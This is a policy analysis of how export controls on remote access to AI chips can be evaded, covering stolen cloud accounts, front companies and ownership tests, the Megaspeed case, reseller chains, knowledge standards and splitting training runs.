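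Some intruders have used stolen accounts to rent chips as well as to use AI services. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack in which the intruder used AI tools to gain full control of an Amazon cloud account. The intruder tried and failed five times to start a P5, a machine with Nvidia H100 chips, then started a less powerful one, according to SecurityBuzz's *Eight Minutes to Admin*. Either a limit on the account or a shortage of machines could explain the failures. The less powerful machine cost about $32.77 an hour, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes*. The intruder also set up a way to keep using it even if the owner revoked the stolen credentials.

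### How much computing power fraud has yielded

To compare these cases with a large training run, the table converts the value of what the accounts yielded into H100s at $5 per chip-hour, the price Heim and Egan assumed. The Amazon machine contains eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip, so the table converts it using TPP instead of price.

| Case or benchmark | Computing power | Rough equivalent in H100s |
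|---|---|---|
| Hijacked Amazon account (eSecurity Planet) | One machine with eight A100s | 2.5 |
| Proxy for stolen model access (Sysdig) | Almost $50,000 in 4.5 days | 90 for 4.5 days |
| Mining fraud (US prosecutors) | $3.5 million in eight months | 120 for eight months |
| Remote Access Rule threshold | 12,000,000 TPP | 758 |
| Training run of 10^26 FLOP in 60 days (Heim and Egan) | 10^26 FLOP | 48,000 |

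These comparisons of value are rough, and they overstate what the fraudsters achieved. The proxy's users received a model's answers but never controlled any chips, so they could not have used that access to train their own model. The mining fraud predated the H100 and used machines spread across many accounts.

Mining can run on scattered machines because each one works alone. Sysdig reports an attack that started more than 500 mining machines in 20 seconds, but the number of machines an attacker can start for mining is weak evidence of how much training they could do. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips constantly exchange results and need very fast connections, so a customer has to rent them together in one place. Low-communication training lets the chips be split across sites, but each site still needs a substantial cluster.

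A large theft would also be hard to hide from the account's owner. Reaching the Remote Access Rule's threshold would take about 300 of the machines from the Amazon case, costing roughly $236,000 a day. A bill of that size would alarm most businesses within days, but a large training run takes weeks or months.

An AI company with thousands of chips on a long contract would be a more promising target, because its quota and usual bill are already large. But it has probably reserved those chips for its own work and would soon notice if someone else were using them. The documented cases suggest that larger thefts would be much harder, although a successful one might stay secret.

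### Barriers to large orders

Providers already have commercial reasons to look closely at large customers. The big cloud providers set quotas, which limit how many machines of each type an account may run. A new account's quota for the most powerful chips is usually low, sometimes zero, and the customer has to request an increase. Someone who takes over an established account inherits its quota but may attract attention by asking for more.

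A false name alone is not enough to rent chips from a provider that requires prepayment. Renting 3,000 H100s for 30 days at $5 per chip-hour costs $10.8 million. If the provider wants a fifth in advance, the customer has to pay about $2.2 million up front, far more than a stolen card will cover. A customer who wants to pay later can expect a credit check, which is hard to pass with an invented business because it has no accounts or trading history to show.

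Large orders also tend to involve sales staff and engineers, who discuss delivery dates, storage and the connections between the chips with the customer. An impostor has to keep up a false story through weeks of conversation with people who know how large clusters are used.

These barriers exist mainly to protect the provider's income, which limits their value for security. The Nebraska man got around quotas and billing rules by persuading staff to relax them. A wealthy customer can pay in advance, and a provider with idle chips may then ask few further questions. Small operators may also be less strict than large cloud providers. Quotas and prepayment therefore stop poor impostors much more reliably than rich ones, who are more likely to approach the provider through a real company.

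### What identity checks achieve at small scale

Identity checks do little to stop a determined person from getting small amounts of computing power. A rejected impostor can try another identity or buy stolen access for $30 a month, so the delay may be very short. The checks are better at deterring casual misuse, because someone who has given a real name and payment card has more to lose.

How well investigators can identify the person behind an account depends on what the provider records. A stolen name leads them to the victim, but records of payments, devices and connections can still link several accounts to the same user. Keeping these records and comparing them over time is probably more useful than demanding one more document at sign-up.

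Stricter checks also burden honest users. Suppose 100,000 people apply for accounts and 100 of them are impostors. If the provider catches 80 percent of the impostors and wrongly rejects 2 percent of everyone else, it stops 80 impostors and turns away 1,998 honest applicants, about 25 for each impostor stopped. These figures are illustrative, but when impostors are rare, even a low error rate can turn away far more honest applicants than impostors. Honest applicants who lack a bank card or have unusual papers are likely to suffer most. Unlike fraudsters, honest applicants can't reapply under another identity after a rejection.

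This objection is strongest against running a full check on every small account, and much weaker against checking customers more closely when they ask for a higher quota. Few customers need hundreds of powerful chips, and a few days of extra paperwork is a small burden for those spending several million dollars.

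## Front companies and hidden ownership

A customer that wants thousands of chips will usually apply as a company. If it is a front company with a real director and enough money to pay in advance, identity checks will not catch it. The provider has to find out who owns or controls the company, and what it finds depends on the kind of link it looks for.

### Ownership, control and the ultimate parent

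The legal owner of a company is whoever appears in its share register, who may be a nominee holding the shares for someone else. The beneficial owner may not be in the register, since control can rest on a contract or a loan. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of a chain of companies, and no other company controls it.

These links can lead to different countries. If a Canadian living in Vancouver owns a group run from Shenzhen, the group's Singaporean subsidiary has a Canadian beneficial owner and a Chinese ultimate parent.

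A company's place of registration reveals little about who owns it or where the owner is based. Apex Enterprise Solutions is a Singaporean company that belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Apex's immediate parent and its ultimate parent, Alibaba Group Holding, are both Cayman Islands companies, and that Alibaba Group Holding has contractual rights to the profits of Alibaba's business in China. Checking only where these companies are registered would turn up Singapore and the Cayman Islands. A test based on headquarters would identify Apex as Chinese, because Alibaba is based in Hangzhou.

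### Three tests on one chain

Suppose a Singaporean company asks the Malaysian data center for 3,000 H100s. Its Singaporean founder owns 40 percent, and a holding company owns the other 60 percent. A Shenzhen company owns 40 percent of the holding company, a Chinese research institute owns 15 percent, and a Singaporean investor owns 45 percent. Both Chinese shareholders are on the Entity List. The holding company's managers work in Singapore.

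Many ownership registers require the name of every person who holds more than 25 percent of a company. An indirect stake is calculated by multiplying the percentages along the chain. The Shenzhen company's stake in the applicant is 0.40 × 0.60, or 24 percent, and the institute's is 9 percent. Both are below the threshold, even if one person owns the whole Shenzhen company. The founder holds 40 percent and the investor 27 percent, so the register names only these two people, both Singaporean.

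A 50 percent test that adds owners' stakes together gives a different result. The US Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule, now suspended, uses such a test for parties on the Entity List. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that listed owners with stakes of 30 and 20 percent together meet the threshold. The rule also works down the ownership chain one company at a time. The two Chinese shareholders together own 55 percent of the holding company, so it is a covered affiliate. Its full 60 percent stake in the applicant then counts, so the applicant is covered too. Multiplying the two percentages would have given the Chinese shareholders only 33 percent of the applicant.

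The third test is where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. The holding company has a majority of the applicant, and nobody has a majority of the holding company. If only voting majorities count, the ultimate parent is the holding company, which has its headquarters in Singapore. A reviewer who looked at control more broadly might ask whether a 40 percent shareholder dominates the holding company's meetings.

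The table also includes two other structures. In one, the Shenzhen company is not on the Entity List, belongs to a single person in Shenzhen, and owns the entire holding company. In the other, the Shenzhen company has spun off its Singaporean cloud unit to five managers, who each own 20 percent. The Shenzhen company lends the new firm 90 percent of the money for equipment and is its only customer. The new firm's staff are former employees of the Shenzhen company.

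| Structure | Chinese owner above 25 percent | Listed owners at 50 percent or more | Ultimate parent's headquarters in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two listed minority shareholders | No (24% and 9%) | Yes (55%, then 60%) | No |
| Unlisted Shenzhen parent | Yes (60%) | No | Yes |
| Spin-off with a Shenzhen lender and customer | No | No | No |

The spin-off passes all three tests, yet it would close within weeks if the Shenzhen company called in its loan or cancelled its contract. Lowering the ownership threshold would not help, because the Shenzhen company owns no shares in the spin-off.

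The Remote Access Rule can still apply to this arrangement, since it covers computing power provided "to or for" a covered customer and calls for data centers to check for control as well as ownership. A data center that asks who will use the chips, who lent the money and how many customers the firm has will learn more than one that asks only for a list of shareholders. The firm might lie about its contracts and payments, but other people would have records of them.

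### What a provider can look up

A national company register is cheap to search and usually lists a company's directors and address, and often its legal shareholders. Many governments also collect the names of beneficial owners, but a provider may not be able to see them. In Singapore, only public agencies can search the beneficial ownership information that companies file with the government. The British Virgin Islands does not publish shareholders' names, so a single company there can prevent an outsider from tracing ownership any further.

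For a few years, European Union member states had to give the general public access to their registers of company ownership. The EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement in November 2022 because it interfered too much with privacy, and several countries then closed their registers to the public. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a "legitimate interest", such as journalists and those who want to avoid money laundering in a planned transaction. A compute provider worried about export controls does not clearly qualify.

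In the United States, the Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report. Ordinary businesses never had access to the database, so the exemption affects providers' own checks less than it affects investigators, who can no longer expect to find an owner on file when they trace a rental to a Delaware company.

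Even a public register may contain false entries. Britain has published the names of people with significant control over companies since 2016, but its registrar did not require them to verify their identities until November 2025.

Commercial databases combine company filings from many countries, sometimes with customs records, and can reveal a chain of ownership that would take a clerk days to piece together. But they have the same gaps as the company registers they draw on, and may take months to show a change of ownership.

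The provider's most flexible tool is its own questionnaire, which can cover owners with stakes below 25 percent, lenders, earlier company names and who has the right to appoint directors. A dishonest customer will answer falsely, but a signed false answer gives the provider a reason to end the contract and may give prosecutors a case.

### The suspended Affiliates Rule

The Entity List traditionally covered only the companies it named, so a listed company's separate subsidiary could buy American goods unless BIS listed the subsidiary too. BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule in September 2025 to end this, and modeled its 50 percent ownership standard on Treasury sanctions practice, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2025).

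The rule was in force for only about six weeks before BIS suspended it in November 2025, under a trade truce in which China suspended export restrictions on rare earths. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that BIS extended the suspension in November 2026. As of December 2026 the rule has not been repealed, and Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) says its requirements will return when the suspension ends unless BIS acts again.

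Even then, the rule will leave gaps because it counts ownership, not control, and does not cover US companies, whoever owns them. The National Law Review notes that a listed party could control a company through board seats without automatically bringing it under the rule. An exporter that knows a company has a listed shareholder but doesn't know the size of the stake must find out the size or apply for a license, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). An exporter that doesn't know about the shareholder lacks this prompt to investigate.

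The rule covers exports of goods, so it would affect a compute provider mainly when the provider buys hardware. A listed company's subsidiary that only rents chips would fall under the Remote Access Rule, if at all.

### Field tests of company agents and banks

Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested whether businesses ask about ownership when the rules tell them to. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), they posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 company-formation agents in 182 countries. International standards call for these agents to establish who their client is, normally from certified identity documents.

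The researchers varied the emails at random. Some came from an apparently harmless customer in a small, rich country. Others hinted at corruption, because the sender worked in government procurement and came from a country known for corruption. Others hinted at terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international rules, and some offered extra money for confidentiality.

Agents did not ask for proper identification in 48 percent of their replies, and in 22 percent they did not ask for any identity document. Agents in well-known tax havens complied more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Agents answered the terrorist-financing emails less often, but many still failed to react to obvious risks. Reminding agents of the rules did not make them more careful, and offering them extra money made them ask for certified documents less often.

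A customer can also shop around. If each agent who replies has an independent 22 percent chance of asking for no documents, five replies give a 71 percent chance of finding at least one who asks for none.

*Banking Bad?*, a later study by the same researchers, tested banks. This time they formed real companies and used them to ask thousands of banks around the world about opening accounts, varying how risky the companies looked. Apparent risk made little difference to how the banks responded. This is more worrying than the agents' failures, because banks have compliance departments and have paid very large fines for weak checks.

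The experiments are relevant to compute providers because they show that businesses do not always make the checks they are required to make, and that front companies are easy to obtain. Anyone who gets one from a careless agent can then show genuine papers to a careful cloud provider.

These rates do not apply to compute providers. The researchers measured replies to emails, and an agent or bank that answered carelessly might have asked for more information before completing the deal. A formation agent earns a modest fee per company, while a rental of 3,000 H100s involves weeks of negotiation and tens of millions of dollars. A contract that large gives a provider more chances to notice something odd, but also more reason to ignore it. Providers outside the United States also risk losing their supply of chips, which formation agents did not. There seems to be no comparable public test of compute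 providers.

The experiments also did not test whether a business that asks for documents can detect a well-prepared front. The Megaspeed case is more relevant to that question.

### Megaspeed's owners on record

Megaspeed is a compute provider, so the most important customer checks were the ones Nvidia and the server makers ran on it as a buyer. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* cites the same total from Bloomberg, but for 2023 to November 2025. The later start is more plausible, since the company had almost no revenue until 2024. Crypto News Navigator reports that Bloomberg counted 136,000 chips in Malaysian and Indonesian customs records.

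The company's ownership changed twice in 2023, as The Straits Times' *Alice Huang's other business* (2026) recounts.

| Period | Shareholder on record | Position of Alice Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Until March 2023 | 7Road, a Chinese gaming group | Had done business with 7Road since at least 2019 |
| March to November 2023 | Huang Le Limited, British Virgin Islands | Director and managing director |
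| From November 2023 | Swiftdata, a Singaporean company that Tan Yong Pong owns outright | Off the board, but still chief executive, chairperson and a key controller, according to Singapore's home affairs ministry |

Since November 2023, Megaspeed would have passed all three tests. A Singaporean owned all of it through a Singaporean company, neither was on the Entity List until late 2026, and the ultimate parent was in Singapore. The sale to Swiftdata came a month after BIS extended its chip license requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. The timing alone doesn't prove evasion, because a real sale to a Singaporean would have been lawful even if the new rule prompted it. But the sale could have been evasion if it was only on paper and left a Chinese company in charge.

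C4ADS concludes only that Megaspeed's network of ultimate beneficial owners "may have ties" to China. Other findings are suggestive but have innocent explanations. Swiftdata's registered address belongs to an interior design firm whose co-founder told The Straits Times he had never heard of Swiftdata. But the two firms share a company secretary, and small companies often use an address their secretary supplies. A relative of Tan's believed he was in China, but his location is weak evidence of who instructs him.

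Alice Huang also owned a Hong Kong firm, VFO, that traded with Megaspeed. The Straits Times found 90 entries in trade records for equipment that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary bought from VFO, and 13 for equipment it sold to VFO. In April 2025 Huang transferred her VFO shares to Linden Vale, a company in the British Virgin Islands whose owner is unknown. Linden Vale has the same address there as Huang Le Limited, but the address is the office of a firm that registers companies, so a great many others share it.

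Mint's *Who is behind China's $270 million AI server network?*, reporting on a Reuters investigation, describes companies linked to Huang's sister and brother-in-law that helped secure financing in China against up to 764 AI servers and computing modules. Mint does not trace that equipment to Megaspeed. The family ties are still relevant to a customer check, but a test that adds up shareholdings will not detect them because they are not ownership stakes.

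### Megaspeed's funding and customers

Megaspeed's assets grew from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, and its liabilities grew from $22.9 million to almost $3 billion. Tan's shares therefore accounted for almost none of the funding, so a check had to look beyond the share register to creditors and customers to find out who was funding the company. The auditors gave the accounts their most favorable opinion, but this kind of audit tests whether accounts are fairly stated, not whether the listed owner is in charge.

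Corporate records show one Chinese source of Megaspeed's finance. In June 2024 its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged equipment and other assets to Alibaba's Apex, and the pledge was still active in November 2026, according to The Business Times. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the pledge secured a loan and covered the whole Malaysian business. Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, alleged that Alibaba may have supplied billions of dollars this way, but nobody has publicly established the amount.

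Alibaba also appears to have been a large customer. *MegaSpeed*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, calls it the primary one. Renting to Alibaba was generally legal avoidance at the time, though BIS now disputes this for arrangements in which a Chinese company used most of a data center. Alibaba's loan and rentals make Megaspeed resemble the spin-off in the table, but they do not show that Alibaba made Megaspeed's decisions.

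An October 2025 investigation claimed that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Megaspeed denies breaking US export rules, and its director Tan says it has hired a US law firm to review its chips, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal*.

### Three governments investigate

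The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in Singapore that June, according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list that month, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Tom's Hardware recounts the New York Times' claim that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia says the Commerce Department permitted the shipments.

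Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025 and learned of Washington's interest only when US inspectors arrived in June. It does not enforce other countries' export controls, so it investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore on the way to Malaysia. The police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense in connection with those declarations. But they concluded that she had given inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed, and the authorities warned her and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026).

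This is the closest any government has come to publishing a finding of concealed control, and the police reached it by investigating and interviewing her. The ownership records alone would have led them to Tan. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since the inquiry began. It also complains that the United States has given it little help getting information from Supermicro, the Californian company that supplied servers.

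Malaysia has published less, although most of Megaspeed's known subsidiaries with large assets are there or in Indonesia. Its trade ministry said in October 2025 that it had strengthened oversight of AI chip exports and was in contact with Washington, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*.

### Consequences in November 2026

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, shows why a customer's ownership history matters. It was spun off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and went on to buy about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, the New York Times reported in October 2025. US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade export controls, and Singapore police said they were also investigating the company. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

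On the day of his return, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies to the Entity List. It will review license applications for them with a presumption of denial, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). A listing reflects the department's view of the risk and does not establish that a company committed a crime. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted chips and that it will contest the decision.

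HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former US export-control official, argues that Megaspeed's listing has little effect because BIS did not extend it to chips made abroad. Megaspeed could still get those chips unless other US rules cover them. The Remote Access Rule's license requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand should cover many of them.

The seven listed companies are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, so the listing also appears to leave out Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. While the Affiliates Rule remains suspended, Megaspeed's restrictions do not apply to the subsidiary. If the rule returns on January 10, 2027, they will apply automatically, provided Megaspeed still owns at least half of it.

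## Resellers and chains of intermediaries

A provider can know exactly who owns its customer but not who uses its chips, because the customer may rent them to someone else. Much of this trade is ordinary business. Resellers buy capacity in bulk, sell it in smaller amounts, bill in the local currency and answer support calls. Integrators combine computing power with software and staff to deliver a finished system.

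### What each party in the chain knows

Suppose the Shenzhen company still wants its 3,000 H100s, but now asks for them under its own name from a Singaporean integrator it has worked with for years. The integrator gets the capacity from a Singaporean reseller, which gets it from a cloud operator. The operator leases its servers from the owner of the Malaysian data center, who bought them from a server builder.

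| Party | What it knows | What it usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Server builder | The data center's order, and how the data center checks its customers | Who rents from the cloud operator |
| Data center owner | The cloud operator's name, and how much power the servers draw | The operator's customers |
| Cloud operator | The reseller's owners and payments, and how busy the chips are | Who works behind the reseller's account |
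| Reseller | The integrator's name and order | The integrator's client |
| Integrator | The Shenzhen company's name and what it asked for | What the server builder asked the data center |
| Shenzhen company | What the chips are for | Possibly whose chips they are |

Suppose too that every supplier checks its direct customer well. The cloud operator correctly finds that the reseller is a real business with Singaporean owners, and the reseller correctly finds the same about the integrator. Only the integrator deals with a company from Shenzhen, and the integrator may never have heard of the Remote Access Rule, because it has never bought a chip. Nobody in the chain has lied and the operator's records are accurate, but they don't include the user.

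A front company usually has to make a false statement at some point, which a provider may catch, but no one makes a false statement here. The operator learns about the user only if it asks the reseller about its customers and the reseller asks the integrator the same. Information can easily get lost on the way. If each party passes on a correct and complete answer 80 percent of the time, the Shenzhen company's name is passed along all four steps from the integrator to the server builder only 41 percent of the time.

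Technical records help the operator only a little. The operator can see which network addresses connect to the servers, but those may belong to an integrator that manages the system for its client. The operator sees even less in a bare-metal rental, where the customer gets whole machines without the operator's software on them. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) questions whether such rentals to Chinese users remain viable, given how BIS now interprets its older control on companies that use most of a data center.

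### The procurement documents of 2024

The main documented case comes from a 2024 Reuters review of more than 50 tender documents posted in public Chinese databases over the previous year. According to VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, which carries the Reuters report, at least 11 state-linked entities had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. Four of them named Amazon Web Services (AWS) as the provider but went through Chinese intermediaries.

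The table shows the four cases that Reuters described in most detail.

| Entity | What it sought | Intermediary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | AWS servers with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, for 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) | Yunda Technology | Bought |
| Zhejiang Lab | AWS computing power for its language model GeoGPT, for 184,000 yuan | None named | The lab says it did not go ahead, which Reuters could not confirm |
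| Sichuan University | 40 million tokens from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service | Sichuan Province Xuedong Technology | Supplied |
| A Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China | 500 servers with eight A100s each | Hefei Advanced Computing Center Operation Management | Contract awarded, cloud provider unknown |

Data Center Dynamics also lists Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College among the entities that used advanced chips through AWS.

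Shenzhen University's purchase was small. The $28,000 it spent would rent eight H100s for about a month at $5 per chip-hour. The tender document does not give the purchase's purpose, and neither the university nor Yunda answered Reuters' questions.

The Suzhou institute's order was far larger, at 4,000 A100s. Those chips have an aggregate TPP of almost 20 million, well above the threshold in today's rule. The US government put the institute's parent university on the Entity List in May 2024, the month after the procurement document named the Hefei company as supplier. But the chips may have been in China, where Nvidia could sell A100s until 2022, so the order is weak evidence about access through foreign clouds.

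Amazon replied that AWS complies with all applicable US laws, including trade laws. Microsoft did not respond. OpenAI said it does not support use of its own services in China, and that Microsoft's policies govern Azure OpenAI. After Reuters contacted it, Amazon added notes to dozens of its Chinese-language posts explaining that some services were not available in its China cloud regions. It also removed several promotional posts without giving a reason.

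The case is an example of legal avoidance. The access was legal at the time, and BIS's later claim about companies that use most of a data center could hardly apply to using eight chips for a month. The university itself also made the purchase public.

Reuters found these purchases because Chinese public bodies publish their tenders. Private companies generally don't, so a similar chain serving one might leave no public trace. It is unclear from Amazon's reply whether it knew who Yunda's customer was. Two former executives said Amazon had sales teams dedicated to Chinese clients. Providers had no legal duty to trace the users, and the case doesn't show that Amazon tried to do so and failed.

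A check based on headquarters would also have flagged Yunda, a Chinese company, even if nobody had identified the university. Chains are harder to detect when the customer the provider sees is outside China. The Chinese companies INF Tech and Tencent reportedly used intermediaries in Indonesia and Japan to access much larger clusters.

### Training on a client's behalf

A client can benefit from restricted chips without renting any. Suppose the Shenzhen company sends its data and model design to a Singaporean AI developer. The developer rents 3,000 H100s in its own name, trains the model and gives the company the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The data center's customer is a real developer that uses the chips itself, but the Shenzhen company gets the same model it would have trained.

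The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, included a warning sign for US cloud providers. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), it applied to providers that train an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and then transfer the weights to that customer. In May 2025 BIS warned that foreign companies could be added to the Entity List for training certain models on behalf of Chinese parties, even if they broke no rule. The warning covered models that could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

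The Remote Access Rule now treats training a model for a covered customer as providing computing power "for" that customer. But Holland & Knight notes that the rule also removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. The developer could therefore train the model in a US data center, where section 744.24 does not apply, and give it to the customer without needing a license under the old weights control. Other controls, such as those on support for military intelligence, might still apply.

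### Managed services and marketplaces

In a managed AI service, the provider runs the model and the customer sends it requests, as Sichuan University planned to do with its Azure tokens. The customer does not control the chips and cannot use them to train its own model, though it may use the model's answers as training data.

Providing models to a covered customer can also count under the Remote Access Rule, but the threshold is hard to apply because TPP measures chips, while a managed service sells tokens. If one cluster answers requests from thousands of companies, the operator has to decide how much of the cluster counts as serving the covered ones.

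Online marketplaces let data centers with idle servers and individuals with a few graphics cards rent out their chips through one website. The marketplace handles the account and the payment, so the owner of a machine may know nothing about its user. The marketplace knows the account holder but doesn't run the machine.

A seller offering eight H100s has about 1 percent of the computing power needed to reach the rule's threshold. A marketplace's machines count together only if they are "linked data centers". A service that spreads one job across many sites and manages them as a single pool might meet that definition, but a website that only lists machines probably wouldn't. Scattered machines suit small jobs best, so marketplaces matter most for customers with modest needs, including non-state groups.

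### What providers ask of their customers

Marketplaces and small providers often open an account for anyone with an email address and a way to pay, and some accept cryptocurrency. Their terms usually rely on promises from the customer, for example that they are not under sanctions and will obey export laws. A broken promise gives the provider grounds to close the account, but a promise does not establish who the user is.

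Terms can also restrict a customer's location but not its ownership. In 2024 Anthropic's terms barred access to its Claude models from China, including through Amazon's Bedrock service, but Anthropic told Reuters that a Chinese company's subsidiary could use Claude if the subsidiary was in a supported country. Since September 2025 Anthropic has excluded companies that are majority-owned from unsupported countries. Under the Remote Access Rule, a Chinese company's subsidiary is a covered customer wherever it is, so a promise about location alone is not enough.

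Nvidia now wants neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI chips, to list their customers and the capacity those customers need before it allocates any chips, according to a report by The Information relayed in Faisal (2026), *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement. Such a list would name the reseller in the Singaporean chain but not the reseller's customers.

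Singh, relaying a CNBC report in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, writes that some sellers have told neoclouds to exclude Chinese firms entirely if they want to keep buying chips. The rule does not require this. It lets data centers serve covered customers up to the threshold without a license. A Chinese firm that wants 50 chips and could lawfully rent them under its own name would now have a reason to go through a reseller.

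Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends that data centers' contracts ban use by restricted countries, ban resale, and let the data center audit customers and suspend service. Banning resale would shorten the chain of intermediaries, but it would also end a legitimate business for many companies.

### What counts as knowledge

A seller needs a license under section 744.24 only if it has "knowledge", which includes awareness of a high probability. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) confirms that this is the export regulations' ordinary definition. The regulations allow the authorities to infer this awareness when someone consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. They don't set a percentage, but a mere possibility is not enough.

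Suppose a cloud operator has two resellers, each renting 3,000 H100s. One has 400 small customers across Asia. Some of them may be Chinese, but the operator has no particular reason to think that covered customers use more than 758 of the chips. The other reseller has a single customer, which it won't name, and has asked the operator for a dedicated data link to Shenzhen. In the second case, an investigator could reasonably conclude that the operator was aware of a high probability that it was serving a covered customer, even though it never learned the customer's name.

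BIS says exporters may not "self-blind" to avoid license requirements, so deliberate ignorance is no defense. It is harder to say how far a company must look when nothing seems wrong.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the seller's duty to check as "two layers deep", covering the data center and its customers. In the Singaporean chain, those two layers are the data center owner and the cloud operator. The reseller is the third layer, the integrator is the fourth and the Shenzhen company is the fifth.

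The restriction itself has no such limit. BIS says it covers "direct or indirect access", so the Shenzhen company's use counts however many companies are in between. But a seller breaks the rule only if it has knowledge, and the note on due diligence expressly mentions only the ownership and control of the data center's customers.

Law firms differ on how much this leaves out. Steptoe treats missing information from the ultimate end user as a red flag as well, one that could count as knowledge for both the data center and its supplier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says more cautiously that operators "may need" information about what their customers do for others. To get it, operators may have to amend their contracts with those customers, who may have to do the same with their own customers.

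The disagreement is over one phrase in the note, which requires a data center to supply "information sufficient to verify compliance with this end use control". Since the control covers indirect access, one can argue that a data center cannot verify compliance if it doesn't know its resellers' customers. Under this broader reading, BIS would then presume that the seller had knowledge. The narrower reading is that the data center has done enough once it has checked who owns and controls its direct customers. The broader reading fits the rule's purpose better, because under the narrower one a single honest intermediary could keep the user out of everyone's records. But the rule is only weeks old, and it is unclear which reading BIS will enforce.

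According to the Federal Register text, BIS's January 2026 policy on licensed chip sales to China instead requires the final recipient itself to have rigorous KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. This puts the duty on a company closer to the users, although that company may also sell through resellers.

### Cost and confidentiality

The main objections to checking a customer's customers concern cost and confidentiality. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the rule to be burdensome, partly because operators will need a reliable way to measure computing power across their whole customer base. Small operators may have no compliance staff to do this. Resellers also have a reason to keep their customers' names from cloud operators, who could approach those customers directly and offer them a lower price.

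The cost objection is strongest for small rentals. Suppose a thorough check of an end user costs $5,000. Renting one H100 for a week at $5 per chip-hour costs $840, so the check would cost about six times as much as the rental. Renting 100 H100s for a year costs about $4.4 million, and the same check would add only about 0.1 percent to that cost. A duty limited to large users would be affordable, but it would encourage customers to split their orders.

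Banking rules suggest a partial solution for resellers that want to keep their customers' names confidential. When one bank lets another bank's customers use its accounts directly, international standards require it to satisfy itself that the other bank has checked those customers and can provide the information on request, but not to check each customer itself. A reseller could similarly withhold its customers' names from the operator, report only how much capacity goes to covered customers, and give the names to an independent auditor or the authorities when asked.

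This arrangement depends on the reseller checking its customers properly, even though it may lose business by doing so. Enforcement is harder in longer chains, such as when the reseller sells to an integrator that has its own customers. The cloud operator can require the reseller to impose the same duties on the integrator, but it has no contract with the integrator to enforce if the integrator ignores them.

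## Splitting a training run to stay below a threshold

Customer checks often apply only to rentals above a certain size, because checking every small one would cost too much. A customer can therefore try to avoid them by splitting one large job into several small ones. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, after the splitting of a large bank transaction into amounts too small to report.

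Structuring has two main forms. In sequential structuring, the customer splits the run into stages and may use a different account or provider for each. Each stage continues from the partly trained model that the previous one produced. In parallel structuring, several clusters train one model at the same time and exchange updates.

Which form of splitting helps depends on what the threshold measures. Some thresholds apply to the total operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident-reporting duties above 10^26 FLOP, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). The Remote Access Rule instead sets a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP for the capacity that a data center provides at one time.

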